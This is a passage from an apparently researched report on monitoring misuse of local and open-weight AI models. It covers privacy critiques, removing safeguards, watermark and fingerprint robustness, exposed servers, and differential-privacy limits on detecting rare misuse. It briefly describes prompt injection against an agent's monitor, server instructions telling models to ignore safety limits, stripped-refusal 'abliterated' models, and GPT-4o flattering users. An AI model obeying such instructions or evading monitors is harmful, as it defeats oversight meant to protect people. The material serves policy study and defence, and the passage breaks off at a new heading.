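An attacker could also use the scanner to frame someone by sending them an innocent-looking picture whose fingerprint matches that of an abuse image. When the paper appeared, WhatsApp saved received pictures to the phone's photo library by default, so the victim might never notice that the picture was there to be scanned. Malware could plant the picture without sending a message. If the device ran an AI agent, attackers could also hide text in a web page to make the agent's monitor wrongly attribute a criminal request to the user.

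A false detection does the most harm when it produces a device-level flag, since the victim may face an investigation. If the phone only contributes to a total, the false detection changes the count by a small, limited amount. If the phone only warns its user, the victim sees a puzzling message and nobody else learns about it.

Software bugs, by contrast, affect all three designs. A local monitor has to read prompts, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that the programs that serve local models already leave readable copies of prompts in memory. But a monitor inside a chat program needs no more access than the program already has. Abelson and colleagues' warning is mostly about scanners with broader access, so it applies less strongly here.

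A warning can also reach the wrong person if the user does not control the device. The paper mentions abusive partners, who often install spying software on family phones, and gay children, whose parents might learn from an alert that their child had shared a nude picture. A chatbot warning such as "You asked about leaving a violent relationship" could be dangerous on a shared tablet. A designer could reduce the risk by showing warnings only within the conversation and keeping no history of them.

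### Offenders who avoid the scanner

Abelson and colleagues also doubt that scanning would catch its intended targets. Users can turn off a scanner that allows it or move to an app without one. Distributors can alter their pictures, and a scanner on their own phone lets them test the changes privately until one works. In one experiment the paper cites, nearly invisible changes hid 99.9% of images from a fingerprint-matching detector. If serious offenders escape, scanning mostly reduces the privacy and security of everyone else.

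The millions of reports from Facebook show that many people do not take such precautions. The paper argues that a large number of reports does not prove much, and it calls for the American authorities to publish how many lead to investigations and convictions. This demand is reasonable, but Levy and Robinson's British arrest figures suggest that catching careless offenders has some value.

Monitoring would be easier to evade with on-device AI than with messaging. According to the paper, most people stay with a messaging app because their contacts use it. A person who generates images alone has no contacts to persuade and can leave a monitored model by downloading an open-weight one, provided their computer can run it. Vendors could therefore lose many of the offenders who worry child-protection groups most, while still monitoring people who never considered switching.

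This objection is much weaker against counts of malfunctions and scam warnings, because the users they are meant to help have no reason to avoid them.

### The December 2026 letter

European researchers are making many of these arguments against "Chat Control", the critics' name for a proposed EU regulation on child sexual abuse. The regulation concerns messaging and other online services, not AI models, but this dispute is also about searching private content. *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 594 researchers had signed an open letter by 1 December. A day later, *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (@Alvy, 2026) put the number above 650 and described the letter as the fifth such warning since 2023.

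The letter's signatories compare scanning private messages to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes and send the footage to the police. They think detectors make too many mistakes and that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent people. They also fear how governments might later use the system. In the passages @Alvy translates, they warn that an undemocratic government could use it to find memes critical of the government as people share them. They expect scanning to inhibit teenagers in particular, and they consider exchanging sexual messages a normal part of growing up.

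The living-room comparison works well for a flag that sends content to the authorities but badly for a private warning. A smoke alarm also monitors the living room, but it alerts only people close enough to hear it, and most households are glad to have one. A sensor that contributed to a statistically noisy national count of arguments would be less intrusive than the camera, though many people would probably still refuse to install it.

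Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’* quotes an earlier letter, from September 2025, as making the broader claim that on-device detection undermines the protections of end-to-end encryption "regardless of its technical implementation". That claim does not apply directly to on-device AI, because end-to-end encryption protects messages sent between devices and a prompt to a local model stays on one device. A reporting channel would still take away the user's reason to expect that nobody else would learn of the prompt.

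The signatories of the December letter support the European Parliament's position that the authorities may analyse the communications of suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, but not those of a whole service or region. For on-device AI, the same principle would let police examine a suspect's computer with a judge's approval but would rule out a monitor that reports on everyone.

### Private use as private thought

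Some opponents of scanning also object that it intrudes on people's thinking. Abelson and colleagues warn that a scanner could read notes that people write for themselves and never intend to send or back up. They argue that a phone's owner regards it as a private tool, and that a scanner would bring the chilling effect of surveillance to the owner's "fingertips and very thoughts".

The argument was about files on a phone, but it extends to prompts. Someone might use a local model to draft an angry letter that they later delete, or to explore a political opinion before deciding that it is wrong. Neither is much like publication. Abelson and colleagues suggest a test that supports this view: whether a system is meant as a private space, regardless of the technology behind it. A file server at home is private, while a blog is public even if it runs on the owner's machine. By this test, a conversation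 with a local model is private until the user shares it.

The argument from private thought, which compares using an on-device model to writing notes, is much stronger for questions and drafts than for sexual images of real children. A notebook cannot turn a request into a realistic picture or a working program. If a person asks an image model for sexual pictures of a real child, the result is a new abuse image as well as a record of what they were thinking, and in many countries it is illegal even if they never show it to anyone.

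A device-level flag would probably deter people from asking questions more than other kinds of reporting, because a misunderstood question could bring them under suspicion. A novelist researching a poisoning might decide not to ask. Reporting only population totals with differential privacy should remove that fear, but only if users understand the guarantee and trust the company to keep it, whatever the value of ε. Abelson and colleagues do not measure the size of this deterrent effect, so it is hard to weigh against the harm that reporting might prevent.

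A private warning threatens freedom of thought least, especially if the user can turn it off. The novelist may find it irritating but can ignore it and keep writing. The freedom-of-thought argument also does not apply to harmful output once the user sends it to someone else. A recipient or a website can then notice it without a monitor on the user's device.

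## The case for monitoring outside the device

Anyone who runs an open-weight model in software they control can leave the monitor out. People who favour monitoring outside the device think this defeats most proposals for telemetry against misuse. They would rather monitor places where models and their output become visible to others, such as on websites that distribute models, on servers left open to the internet, and in the images and messages that other people receive.

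### Why removing a monitor is easy

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe filters that run alongside an open-weight model as trivial for its users to disable. Safeguards trained into the model are only a little harder to avoid, since most users can rely on somebody else to remove them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users then download and run. This happened to gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI had delayed in July 2025 for extra safety tests. Hundreds of versions without its refusals have appeared since its release, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

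The developer also can't take back a released model. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's cloud model GPT-4o with its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a developer stops offering the file, that only slows its spread.

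A removable monitor can still do some good. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) says that add-on safeguards help prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people. Many offenders have incriminated themselves on Facebook, which suggests that carelessness is common. But a monitored local model will probably refuse to make abuse images, which gives someone who wants them a reason to switch to another version besides avoiding the monitor. The version that agrees to make them is likely to come without a monitor, so even a careless offender may end up unmonitored.

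### Making the device prove what it runs

Supporters of telemetry can reply that a computer should have to prove it is running the monitor before it can use the model. Remote attestation already lets a phone check a company's server. Here the check would go the other way, and a company would check the user's own device. One possible design would work as follows:

1. The developer publishes the model's weights only in encrypted form.
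2. A security chip in the user's computer records a fingerprint of each program that loads, including the one that runs the model and its monitor. The chip signs this record with a key that the computer's owner cannot read.
3. The computer sends the signed record to the developer's key server, which compares it with a list of approved programs.
4. If everything matches, the server sends a decryption key. The computer decrypts the weights in protected memory, where the owner can use them but not copy them.

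Tse and colleagues discuss two of the ingredients, encrypted parameters and keys managed by the graphics processor. They consider both promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on the largest models. Models small enough for a phone would presumably be easier to protect.

This design would take so much control away from the owner that it would be hard to keep calling the model open-weight. Changing the program that runs the model would change the program's fingerprint, so a hobbyist who wrote a faster version of llama.cpp would need the developer's approval to use it with the model. Researchers would also need approval to examine or retrain the model. Whoever ran the key server could see which computers use the model and cut any of them off.

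The hardware protecting the weights would also have to withstand attacks by the device's owner. An enclave in a data centre protects data from the company that runs the machine, which has a reputation to lose, whereas an owner has the device at home and can attack it for as long as they like. One successful attack would be enough to defeat the protection, because that owner could publish the decrypted weights for everyone else.

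Attestation would do nothing about the models people already have. To control those, devices would have to refuse any model that the device manufacturer had not approved. Older computers would still run them, and since a model is just a large file of numbers, users could rearrange the file until a newer device no longer recognised it as a model. Restricting computers to approved software would mean giving up general-purpose computing to stop a small number of offenders, who could still use older machines. Attestation makes more sense for vendor-controlled models, where the vendor already decides what runs.

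### Cloud misuse as a proxy

Developers who cannot see how people use an open-weight model can study a similar model in the cloud. Tse and colleagues recommend watching for abuse of comparable commercial services to infer what people may be doing with downloaded models. For example, Google caught malicious programs requesting code from Gemini. A defender who learns of that technique can expect criminals to try it with a local model, as the PromptLock prototype did.

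Cloud data is a much better proxy for the methods people use than for how common those methods are, because people who fear detection avoid the cloud. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have seen offenders warn one another not to make abuse images with cloud models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might keep the data and trace it to them. Some forums ban members who try. If cloud services received fewer requests for such images, the figures alone would not show whether fewer people wanted them or more people had moved to local models.

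### Models on hosting sites

People usually get open-weight models from public websites, the best known being Hugging Face. Anyone can search it for modified versions, and thousands carry labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning someone has deliberately removed the model's refusals. Researchers can also trace which models were derived from which. This would show a developer how quickly others remove the refusals from a new release, without any information about individual users.

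Download figures are harder to interpret. An automated system may download the same file many times, while a single download may supply a whole company or forum. Wanting an uncensored model is weak evidence of bad intent, because refusals can also frustrate novelists and security researchers.

Tse and colleagues see hosting sites, which can also count downloads, as the natural place for identity checks and other access controls, now that people can use a model without going through its developer. These checks would collect less than a monitor on the device, because a site would learn that someone had downloaded a model but not what they asked it. But a record of who downloaded uncensored models would still be sensitive, and people could avoid the checks by getting the file from a friend.

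The worst models often do not appear on public sites. In December 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 custom models on one dark web forum, some trained to reproduce the likeness of known abuse victims or child actors. Most such models are LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a larger image model produces. An offender can train one on an ordinary laptop in as little as 15 minutes, using 20 to 30 pictures of a child. The files are small enough to share privately.

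The British government responded by proposing a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Police who find such a generator while searching a suspect's computer could then act on the file itself, without a record of each prompt.

### Watermarks in a model's text

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to a model's output so that a detector can recognise it later. Most text watermarks work by secretly favouring some words as the model chooses its next word. A detector that can identify the favoured words then checks whether they appear more often than expected. This method fails when users control the model, because they can run it without the watermarking step.

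Researchers have therefore tried to build the pattern into the weights. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, alter only the model's last layer. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, and the last layer multiplies this by a matrix *U* to give every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score. OpenStamp adds a second matrix, so that the scores become

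(*U* + Δ*W*)*h* = *Uh* + Δ*Wh*

The extra term, Δ*Wh*, groups passages by meaning, picks one of several secret token lists based on the group, and slightly raises the scores of tokens on that list. Because the list depends on meaning, a paraphrase tends to keep some of the pattern.

To test a text, the developer compares how likely each token is under the watermarked model and under the original. The detector's score is the average of

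log(*p*<sub>watermarked</sub> / *p*<sub>original</sub>)

over all the tokens. Text from the watermarked model contains more of the favoured tokens, so it scores higher.

When Bakshi and colleagues set the detector to flag 1% of text that did not come from the model, it caught more than 99% of watermarked 200-token passages. After another language model paraphrased the passages, the detector still caught 91% for one model and 79% for another. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that a model fits on a smaller computer, made almost no difference. The researchers also tried wiping the last layer and training a new one, as an attacker could, but after training on 800 million tokens of text the model still wrote very badly.

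Ordinary retraining did more damage. After the researchers trained a watermarked model to follow instructions, the detector caught nearly all its news-style text but only 70% of its answers to instructions, which are closer to what a person would get from a chatbot.

Other watermarks do worse when users merge two models by blending their weights. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) found that an even blend cut detection of the GaussMark watermark from about 89% to 34%, and it proposes a training method that helps other watermarks survive merging. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that detection of its own watermark fell from 96% to 58% after merging and to 75% after quantisation. The watermark in *OpenMarkX* (2025) withstood retraining better than the other watermarks tested, but its detection rate still fell to 17% after 1,500 training steps. All these figures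 are for detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of other text, but the tests used different models and texts, so they don't rank the methods reliably.

These results suggest that a watermark can survive when a user shrinks a model to fit a laptop, but probably not when a user tries to remove it. OpenStamp also requires the developer to keep the original last layer secret, so it can't be used for any model whose original weights are already public. Even a perfect text watermark would identify only the model that wrote a message, so a developer could learn that its model was writing scam emails but not which of several million downloaders had sent them.

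### Fingerprints of the model itself

A model fingerprint identifies a model rather than its output. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) explains that a fingerprint can use features the model already has, so unlike a watermark, it can work on models that developers have already released. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar model on a website or a seized computer could use a fingerprint to work out which public model it came from.

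Some of these fingerprints are very durable. *SELF* (2025) computes one from the weights and tests whether an attacker can disguise a copy of Meta's Llama 2 by retraining it. The fingerprint stayed close to the original even when retraining made the model work much worse. Attempts to make the copy resemble an unrelated model, Qwen 2.5, also damaged it without producing a convincing match.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret prompt. An investigator can then test a model without seeing its weights, such as one offered as an online service. Fingerprints vary widely in how well they survive further training. In tests reported in *DNF* (2026), two further rounds of training removed every fingerprint of one kind, which used natural-sounding prompts, but none of another, which used rare tokens.

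The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because they are useful to investigators even though someone can get around them with effort. The Institute thinks the main obstacle to adoption is getting hosting sites to use them. Like other forensic evidence, they help after someone has found a suspicious file, but they do not help find it.

### Scans for exposed servers

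Some local models are visible from the internet because their owners have exposed them. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by the internet-scanning company Censys and SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, found 175,108 machines exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days.

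Most of the machines appeared only briefly. The scanners saw 36% of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. This is one reason the total is so much larger than the 32,723 Ollama servers that Ibrahim and colleagues counted on a single day.

Researchers can scan a machine from outside to see what it offers, without installing a monitor on it. Nearly half of the machines listed tool use, such as running code or contacting other software, among their models' capabilities. Most used versions of the same few models, with Meta's Llama family the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. At least 201 used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers could read these instructions only where they were visible from outside the server.

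Such findings give developers a rough idea of which models people run and help security teams find machines that need protection, but they are weak evidence about misuse. SentinelLABS warns that a criminal can run spam or phishing work on someone else's open server, leaving the owner to pay for the electricity and making the traffic seem to come from an ordinary household. The owner of a suspicious server may therefore be a victim. Owners are also hard to find because the researchers could not classify the network behind nearly a fifth of the machines.

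A bigger limitation is that the scan covers only people who changed the default setting, deliberately or by mistake. Somebody who uses Ollama privately on a laptop does not appear in it. That is good for their privacy, but it means researchers could not estimate how many people misuse local models even from a complete scan.

### Abuse images that reach investigators

Investigators can also start from the harm. Most of what outsiders know about the misuse of local image models comes from abuse images that someone shared. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The number of AI-generated videos had risen from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

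These totals include images from cloud services, but good evidence suggests that local models play a large part. The Foundation calls open-source models the tool of choice for offenders who make such images, and *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) identifies modified open-weight image models as the most common tool. Image files sometimes record the model, software and LoRA that produced them. Offenders can delete this information, and some images are so realistic that analysts know they are artificial only because they recognise the child and know the event never happened.

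The count may not rise at the same rate as the number of images offenders make. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the figures partly depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025, which may help explain the jump in videos. The figures exclude images that stay on the offender's computer or move only through encrypted channels. Rules that require companies to report incidents could add some cases, but a company can report only the incidents it knows about.

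Even so, this evidence shows that harm has occurred, unlike any signal from a device. An analyst can see the image and may be able to help identify the child, whereas a monitor on the device would have to guess whether a prompt was serious. But the analyst sees the image only after somebody has made it, and usually after others have seen it.

### Withholding the most dangerous capabilities

People who accept that nobody can monitor open-weight models from the inside disagree about what to do next. Some conclude that the developer has to prevent the worst misuse before release, because it cannot do so afterward.

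Tse and colleagues take this view. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models. They advise developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model after retraining it, and to suspend the release if the model crosses a red line, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a cloud model, because the developer cannot close accounts or add a filter later.

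Developers have options other than suspension. In August 2026, Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, then a wider group got access through the cloud, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This gave the company time to watch how people used the model and change its mind before it published the weights. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users with approved purposes.

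Developers can also try to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous capability by removing the relevant material from its training data. Retraining on a few examples can undo a model's refusals because the model still has the underlying knowledge. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject first. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners found that filtering the data could be more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, with no significant loss of performance.

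Filtering training data seems to work better for some dangers than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can keep whole areas of science out of a model, but does not reliably prevent simpler behaviour such as toxic language. It is also unclear how a developer could remove hacking skills while keeping those needed for defence. An attacker can supply missing facts by giving the model documents to read. Filtering is unlikely to stop someone from making images of a particular child, since a LoRA can teach a model that child's face in 15 minutes.

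The best argument for withholding is that a decision by a few developers can replace surveillance of everyone else. If a model cannot help make a biological weapon, nobody needs to check whether its users are asking it to. Withholding too much is also easier to correct than releasing too much, because a developer can publish weights later but cannot recall them once they are published.

One company's caution does not bind its competitors. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable safety tests, which is why Petropoulos and colleagues want shared standards. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Without an agreement, withholding a capability may gain less than a year before others release it, and the value of that time depends on how others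 use it.

### Strengthening defences against the harm

Others would accept that some people will use open-weight models without oversight, and would focus on making the resulting attacks fail. Someone who gets a dangerous genetic sequence from a local model still has to obtain the DNA. Companies that make DNA can stop that person by screening orders, without knowing that AI was involved. Similarly, fixing a vulnerability in a power company's software blocks attacks that exploit it, whether a local model, a cloud model or a human hacker wrote the code.

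Monitoring outside the device covers models that are already on people's computers and models from countries that ignore release standards, and it doesn't require anyone to read a prompt. It also lets society keep the benefits of open models, including some for defence. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, which lets them respond to attacks faster and depend less on a few suppliers.

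But the approach needs a point at which someone can stop the harm, and not every crime has one. A person who makes abuse images at home does not need to order anything from a laboratory. Websites can block the images and police can investigate those who share them, but by then much of the damage to the child in the picture has been done. Defences also take time to build. A hospital may need months to replace vulnerable software, while an attacker can download a new model on the day it comes out.

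The two policies can support each other. In Tse and colleagues' framework, how much capability a developer can safely release depends partly on how well society can withstand its misuse, so better DNA screening would justify more open releases. The disagreement is about what to do while the defences are still weak. For biological weapons, the case for waiting seems stronger, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and relatively few developers can build the most capable models. For abuse images, it is too late to withhold the capability, and the practical choices are to remove the images, act against the people who trade custom models, and find the children.

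## Can rare misuse be found in private data?

Monitoring outside the device misses any misuse that stays on it. Detecting that misuse would require data from the device, and whether this data can reveal it while still protecting everyone's privacy depends mostly on arithmetic.

Suppose that 10 million devices run the same model, and that in one week the owners of 100 of them, or one in 100,000, use it for something seriously harmful. Each device has a detector that records a yes if its owner misused the model that week and a no otherwise. Assume for now that the detector never makes a mistake and that nobody switches it off. The vendor wants to know roughly how many devices recorded a yes.

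### The definition of differential privacy

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Take two databases, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one person's data, and a program *M* that adds some randomness to its answers. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

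P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

In the example, *D* could contain a yes from Alice's phone and *D*′ a no, with all other answers the same. *S* could be any result that would harm Alice. If δ is zero, her answer can multiply the chance of that result by at most e^ε. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) calls this factor the risk multiplier. At ε = 1 it is about 2.7, so if the result has a 1% chance when her phone holds a no, it has at most a 2.7% chance when her phone holds a yes. A δ above zero lets the chance slightly exceed this limit.

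The rule also applies with *D* and *D*′ swapped, so it limits what anyone can learn from a "no" answer as well. It covers every later use of the output, so a vendor can't weaken the guarantee by analysing the published result further.

### Noise added on each device

Each phone can randomise its own answer, so that the vendor can't rely on any single answer being true. The simplest method is randomised response, which social scientists have used for decades to ask people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. A phone keeps its true answer with probability *p* = e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise reverses it, as BinaryShield does with each bit of a fingerprint. At ε = 1, *p* is about 73%. A yes from Alice's phone therefore proves very little, because 27% of phones whose true answer is no also send a yes.

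The vendor can correct for these false answers on average. If *n* phones reply and *Y* of them say yes, its estimate of the true number is

(*Y* − *n*(1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

Wang, Blocki and colleagues, in *Locally Differentially Private Protocols for Frequency Estimation*, work out how far such estimates vary. For a yes-or-no question, the standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake, is

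√*n* · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1)

When 10 million phones send randomized yes-or-no reports at ε = 1, the estimated number of misusers is typically off by about 3,000, so 100 real cases can't be distinguished from noise. About 2.7 million phones without misuse report yes by chance, a number that typically varies by about 1,400 in either direction. Misuse on 100 phones adds only about 46 yeses to the total that would be expected without it.

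Adding phones helps very slowly because, at a constant rate of misuse, cases grow in proportion to *n* while the error grows with √*n*. At one case per 100,000 phones, the vendor would need about 83 billion phones for the cases to reach three times the standard error, a common threshold for a clear signal. The vendor could instead weaken the privacy guarantee until 100 cases among 10 million phones met that threshold, but this would require an ε of about 9 and a risk multiplier of about 9,000.

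A better algorithm would not make the method work. *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) proves exactly how small the error can be, closing a large gap that an earlier proof had left between the best known algorithm's error and the proven lower bound. *Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) finds the same √*n* penalty for a wider class of problems. If adding noise to the total forces an error of at least α/ε, adding noise on each device forces an error of roughly α√*n*/ε.

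On-device noise works much better for common events than for rare ones. Google has used it in Chrome to look for malicious programs that change people's homepage or search engine. Wang and colleagues describe settings for this with ε between about 4.4 and 7.8. They also tested several methods on 8 million clicks at a Hungarian news site. At ε = 4, the best method reliably identified fewer than 200 of the site's 41,270 pages. The rest had too few clicks to distinguish from noise.

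### Noise added once to the total

The result is very different if the system can add up the true answers before adding noise. It can do this with an enclave or secure aggregation, as in the systems Google and Meta have built.

The usual method draws random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the answer. Alice's phone can change a count of devices by at most one, so Δ is 1 and the standard deviation of the noise is

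√2 / ε

At ε = 1 this is about 1.4. The vendor might publish 99 or 102 instead of 100, and the chance that the figure is off by more than 5 is below 1%. The number of phones does not appear in the formula, so the error would be the same with a billion phones.

*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode et al., 2024) explains that analysts at Meta can choose for each question whether the phone or the enclave adds the noise. For an event as rare as one in 100,000, only adding noise to the total gives a useful result.

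The vendor can keep the noise small by counting each device once, however many harmful requests it made. If it counted requests instead, and one person could make 300 in a week, the sensitivity would rise to 300 and the standard deviation of the noise to about 424, because the noise has to hide all of that person's requests.

### Many questions, one privacy budget

If the published total were 100, the vendor would also want to know which kind of misuse it was, whether a new safeguard had reduced it, and whether it was still happening the next week. Each new count about the same people weakens the privacy guarantee. Kairouz and colleagues give the basic rule that *k* answers that each satisfy ε-differential privacy together satisfy *k*ε-differential privacy, so engineers treat ε as a budget.

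If the vendor wants to ask 100 questions and keep the total ε at 1, each question gets ε = 0.01, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of

√2 / 0.01 ≈ 141

The 100 cases disappear again. At one question a week, the vendor would reach this point in less than two years.

Better accounting of privacy loss reduces the noise somewhat. If the vendor accepts a δ of one in a million, an improved rule that Kairouz and colleagues cite allows each question an ε of about 0.018, which lowers the noise to about 77. They then prove a tighter rule that gives the exact worst-case privacy loss. Even with these rules, noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions.

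The vendor can also divide the budget unevenly. If it reserved half for the count of serious misuse, the noise in that count would have a standard deviation of only 2.8, but the other 99 answers would become much less accurate. This seems sensible for a safety team, though it works only if the team knows in advance which question matters most.

Companies often avoid the problem by renewing the budget, as Google does each week with its keyboard's ε of about 1.1. By the basic rule, a phone that took part every week for a year could reach a combined ε of about 57. Although each weekly ε is small, the combined bound alone guarantees almost no protection for a habit that shows up in every week's data. This is a worst-case limit, and an attacker would probably learn much less in practice.

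### Minimum group sizes

Many systems also withhold results about too few people, as Meta's does with the Scam Alert counts. Cheu and colleagues planned to add a similar option at Google that would release a result only if at least *k* devices contributed to it.

With a minimum group size of 50, the system would report the total of 100 cases. But if the vendor wanted that total broken down by five kinds of misuse and ten countries, the 50 groups would average two cases each, and the system would probably suppress them all. The rule removes the rare categories that a safety team most wants to see, because reporting a category with two people in it may identify them.

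Differential privacy can require its own threshold when nobody has listed the possible categories beforehand. If Alice is the only person who has asked for a certain thing, that category's appearance in the results would reveal her request. Suppose the chance of revealing a category that contains only one person must be at most one in a million. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the system has to drop every category whose noisy count is below about 14. At ε = 0.01, the threshold rises to about 1,300.

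Google's system also lets an analyst supply the list of categories with the question. The system can then publish a noisy count for every category on the list, even if the count is close to zero, because a category's presence in the results reveals nothing. A vendor could use this to track a known form of misuse while it was still rare, but a new form would have to spread much further before it showed up.

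A minimum group size also protects people less well than noise does, because a dishonest operator could reach the minimum with fake devices, as Cheu and colleagues point out.

### When the detector makes mistakes

So far the detector has been perfect. Suppose now that it catches 90% of misusers and has a false positive rate of only 0.1%. Of the 100 misusers, it flags 90. Of the 9,999,900 innocent owners, it flags about 10,000. If *r* is the share of misusers the detector catches, *f* its false positive rate and *b* the share of all users who are misusers (the base rate), the share of flags that are correct is

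*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Only 90 of about 10,090 flags, or 0.9%, would be correct. Anyone who investigated these flags would accuse more than 110 innocent people for every guilty one. To make half the flags correct, the vendor would have to reduce the false positive rate to about one in 111,000.

The calculation also depends on how often the detector runs. If it checked each prompt separately with the same 0.1% error rate, and mistakes were independent, an innocent person who wrote 1,000 prompts in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

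A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a second detector examines only the flagged cases, catches 90% of the misusers among them and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent people. About 100 innocent people and 81 misusers would remain flagged, so 45% of the flags would be correct. But two classifiers with similar training may make the same mistakes. Correlated mistakes were also the weak point of Apple's 30-match threshold.

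False flags also inflate totals, as with the auto-rater for summaries, but they are much harder to correct for when misuse is rare. In this example, the total would be about 10,090 instead of 100, and the vendor could subtract the expected false flags only if it knew the false positive rate very precisely. A true rate of 0.11% instead of 0.10% would add 1,000 false flags, ten times the number of misusers. The vendor would have to test the detector on about 110 million innocent examples to estimate the rate closely enough to detect 100 cases. Even then, the number of false flags would typically vary by about 100 by chance.

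Changes over time are a little easier to see, because a steady error rate affects every week equally. But if misuse doubled, total flags would rise only from 10,090 to 10,180. A popular crime drama that led innocent people to ask 5% more suspicious-sounding questions could add 500 flags in the same week. Privacy noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 is negligible by comparison. For rare misuse, the vendor would therefore gain much more from a better detector than from a weaker privacy guarantee.

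The accuracy a detector can reach depends heavily on its task. NeuralHash, for example, only has to recognise copies of known images. At the error rate Apple measured, it would probably produce no false matches across 10 million devices with one new photo each.

Recognising a reworded text is much harder. Gill and colleagues tested BinaryShield, Microsoft's system for cloud services, on paraphrases, and their results imply a false positive rate of about 8%. If BinaryShield searched 10 million prompts that included 100 versions of a known attack, at the same setting, it would find 95 of them along with about 800,000 false matches. A stricter setting would reduce the false matches but miss more attacks.

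A classifier that judges new prompts on a phone has a task more like BinaryShield's than NeuralHash's. It would have to be thousands of times more accurate than BinaryShield was in that test for most of its flags to be correct when misuse is as rare as one in 100,000. People can also deliberately evade a detector, so its results on ordinary test data probably overstate how well it would work against those who try.

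### A private alarm about one person

A device-level flag raises a different problem. If a vendor wants an alarm about one particular user and also promises her differential privacy, the alarm and the promise cannot both be useful. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives this in a few lines.

Let the alarm catch 90% of misusers. If Alice misuses the model, the chance that it stays silent is 10%. Her data can change the chance of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, and silence is an outcome. If she is innocent, the chance of silence is therefore at most

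e^ε × 10% = 2.7 × 10% ≈ 27%

at ε = 1, with δ at zero. The alarm must go off for at least 73% of innocent people, or about 7.3 million devices in the example.

Kairouz and colleagues state the general rule, in which *F* is the chance of a false alarm and *M* the chance of a missed case:

*F* + e^ε · *M* ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε · *F* + *M* ≥ 1 − δ

They also prove the converse, that any system that always satisfies both inequalities is differentially private. The trade-off between these errors is therefore equivalent to the guarantee of differential privacy, and no differentially private design can avoid it.

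A vendor that accepted more missed cases would still detect misuse poorly. *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) shows that at least one of the two error rates must be 1/(1 + e^ε) or higher, which is 27% at ε = 1. If both rates were 27%, the alarm would miss 27 of the 100 misusers and flag 2.7 million innocent people.

The vendor can escape by choosing a larger ε. For an alarm that catches 90% of misusers in the example, these are the best results the two inequalities allow with δ at zero:

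| ε | Risk multiplier (e^ε) | Innocent people flagged, at least | Share of alarms that are correct, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.3 million | 0.001% |
| 3 | 20 | 450,000 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 150 | 61,000 | 0.15% |
| 6.8 | 900 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 11.5 | 99,000 | 90 | 50% |

An alarm about a user is useful only if it greatly raises the estimated probability that the user is a misuser. If one user in 100,000 is a misuser, the alarm must multiply the odds by about 100,000 to make them even. Differential privacy limits that factor to e^ε, so the vendor needs an ε of at least 11.5, and a larger one if misuse is rarer. An ε that large gives users almost no privacy protection.

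None of this restricts a warning that only Alice sees, because differential privacy limits what other people learn.

### Protecting only the innocent

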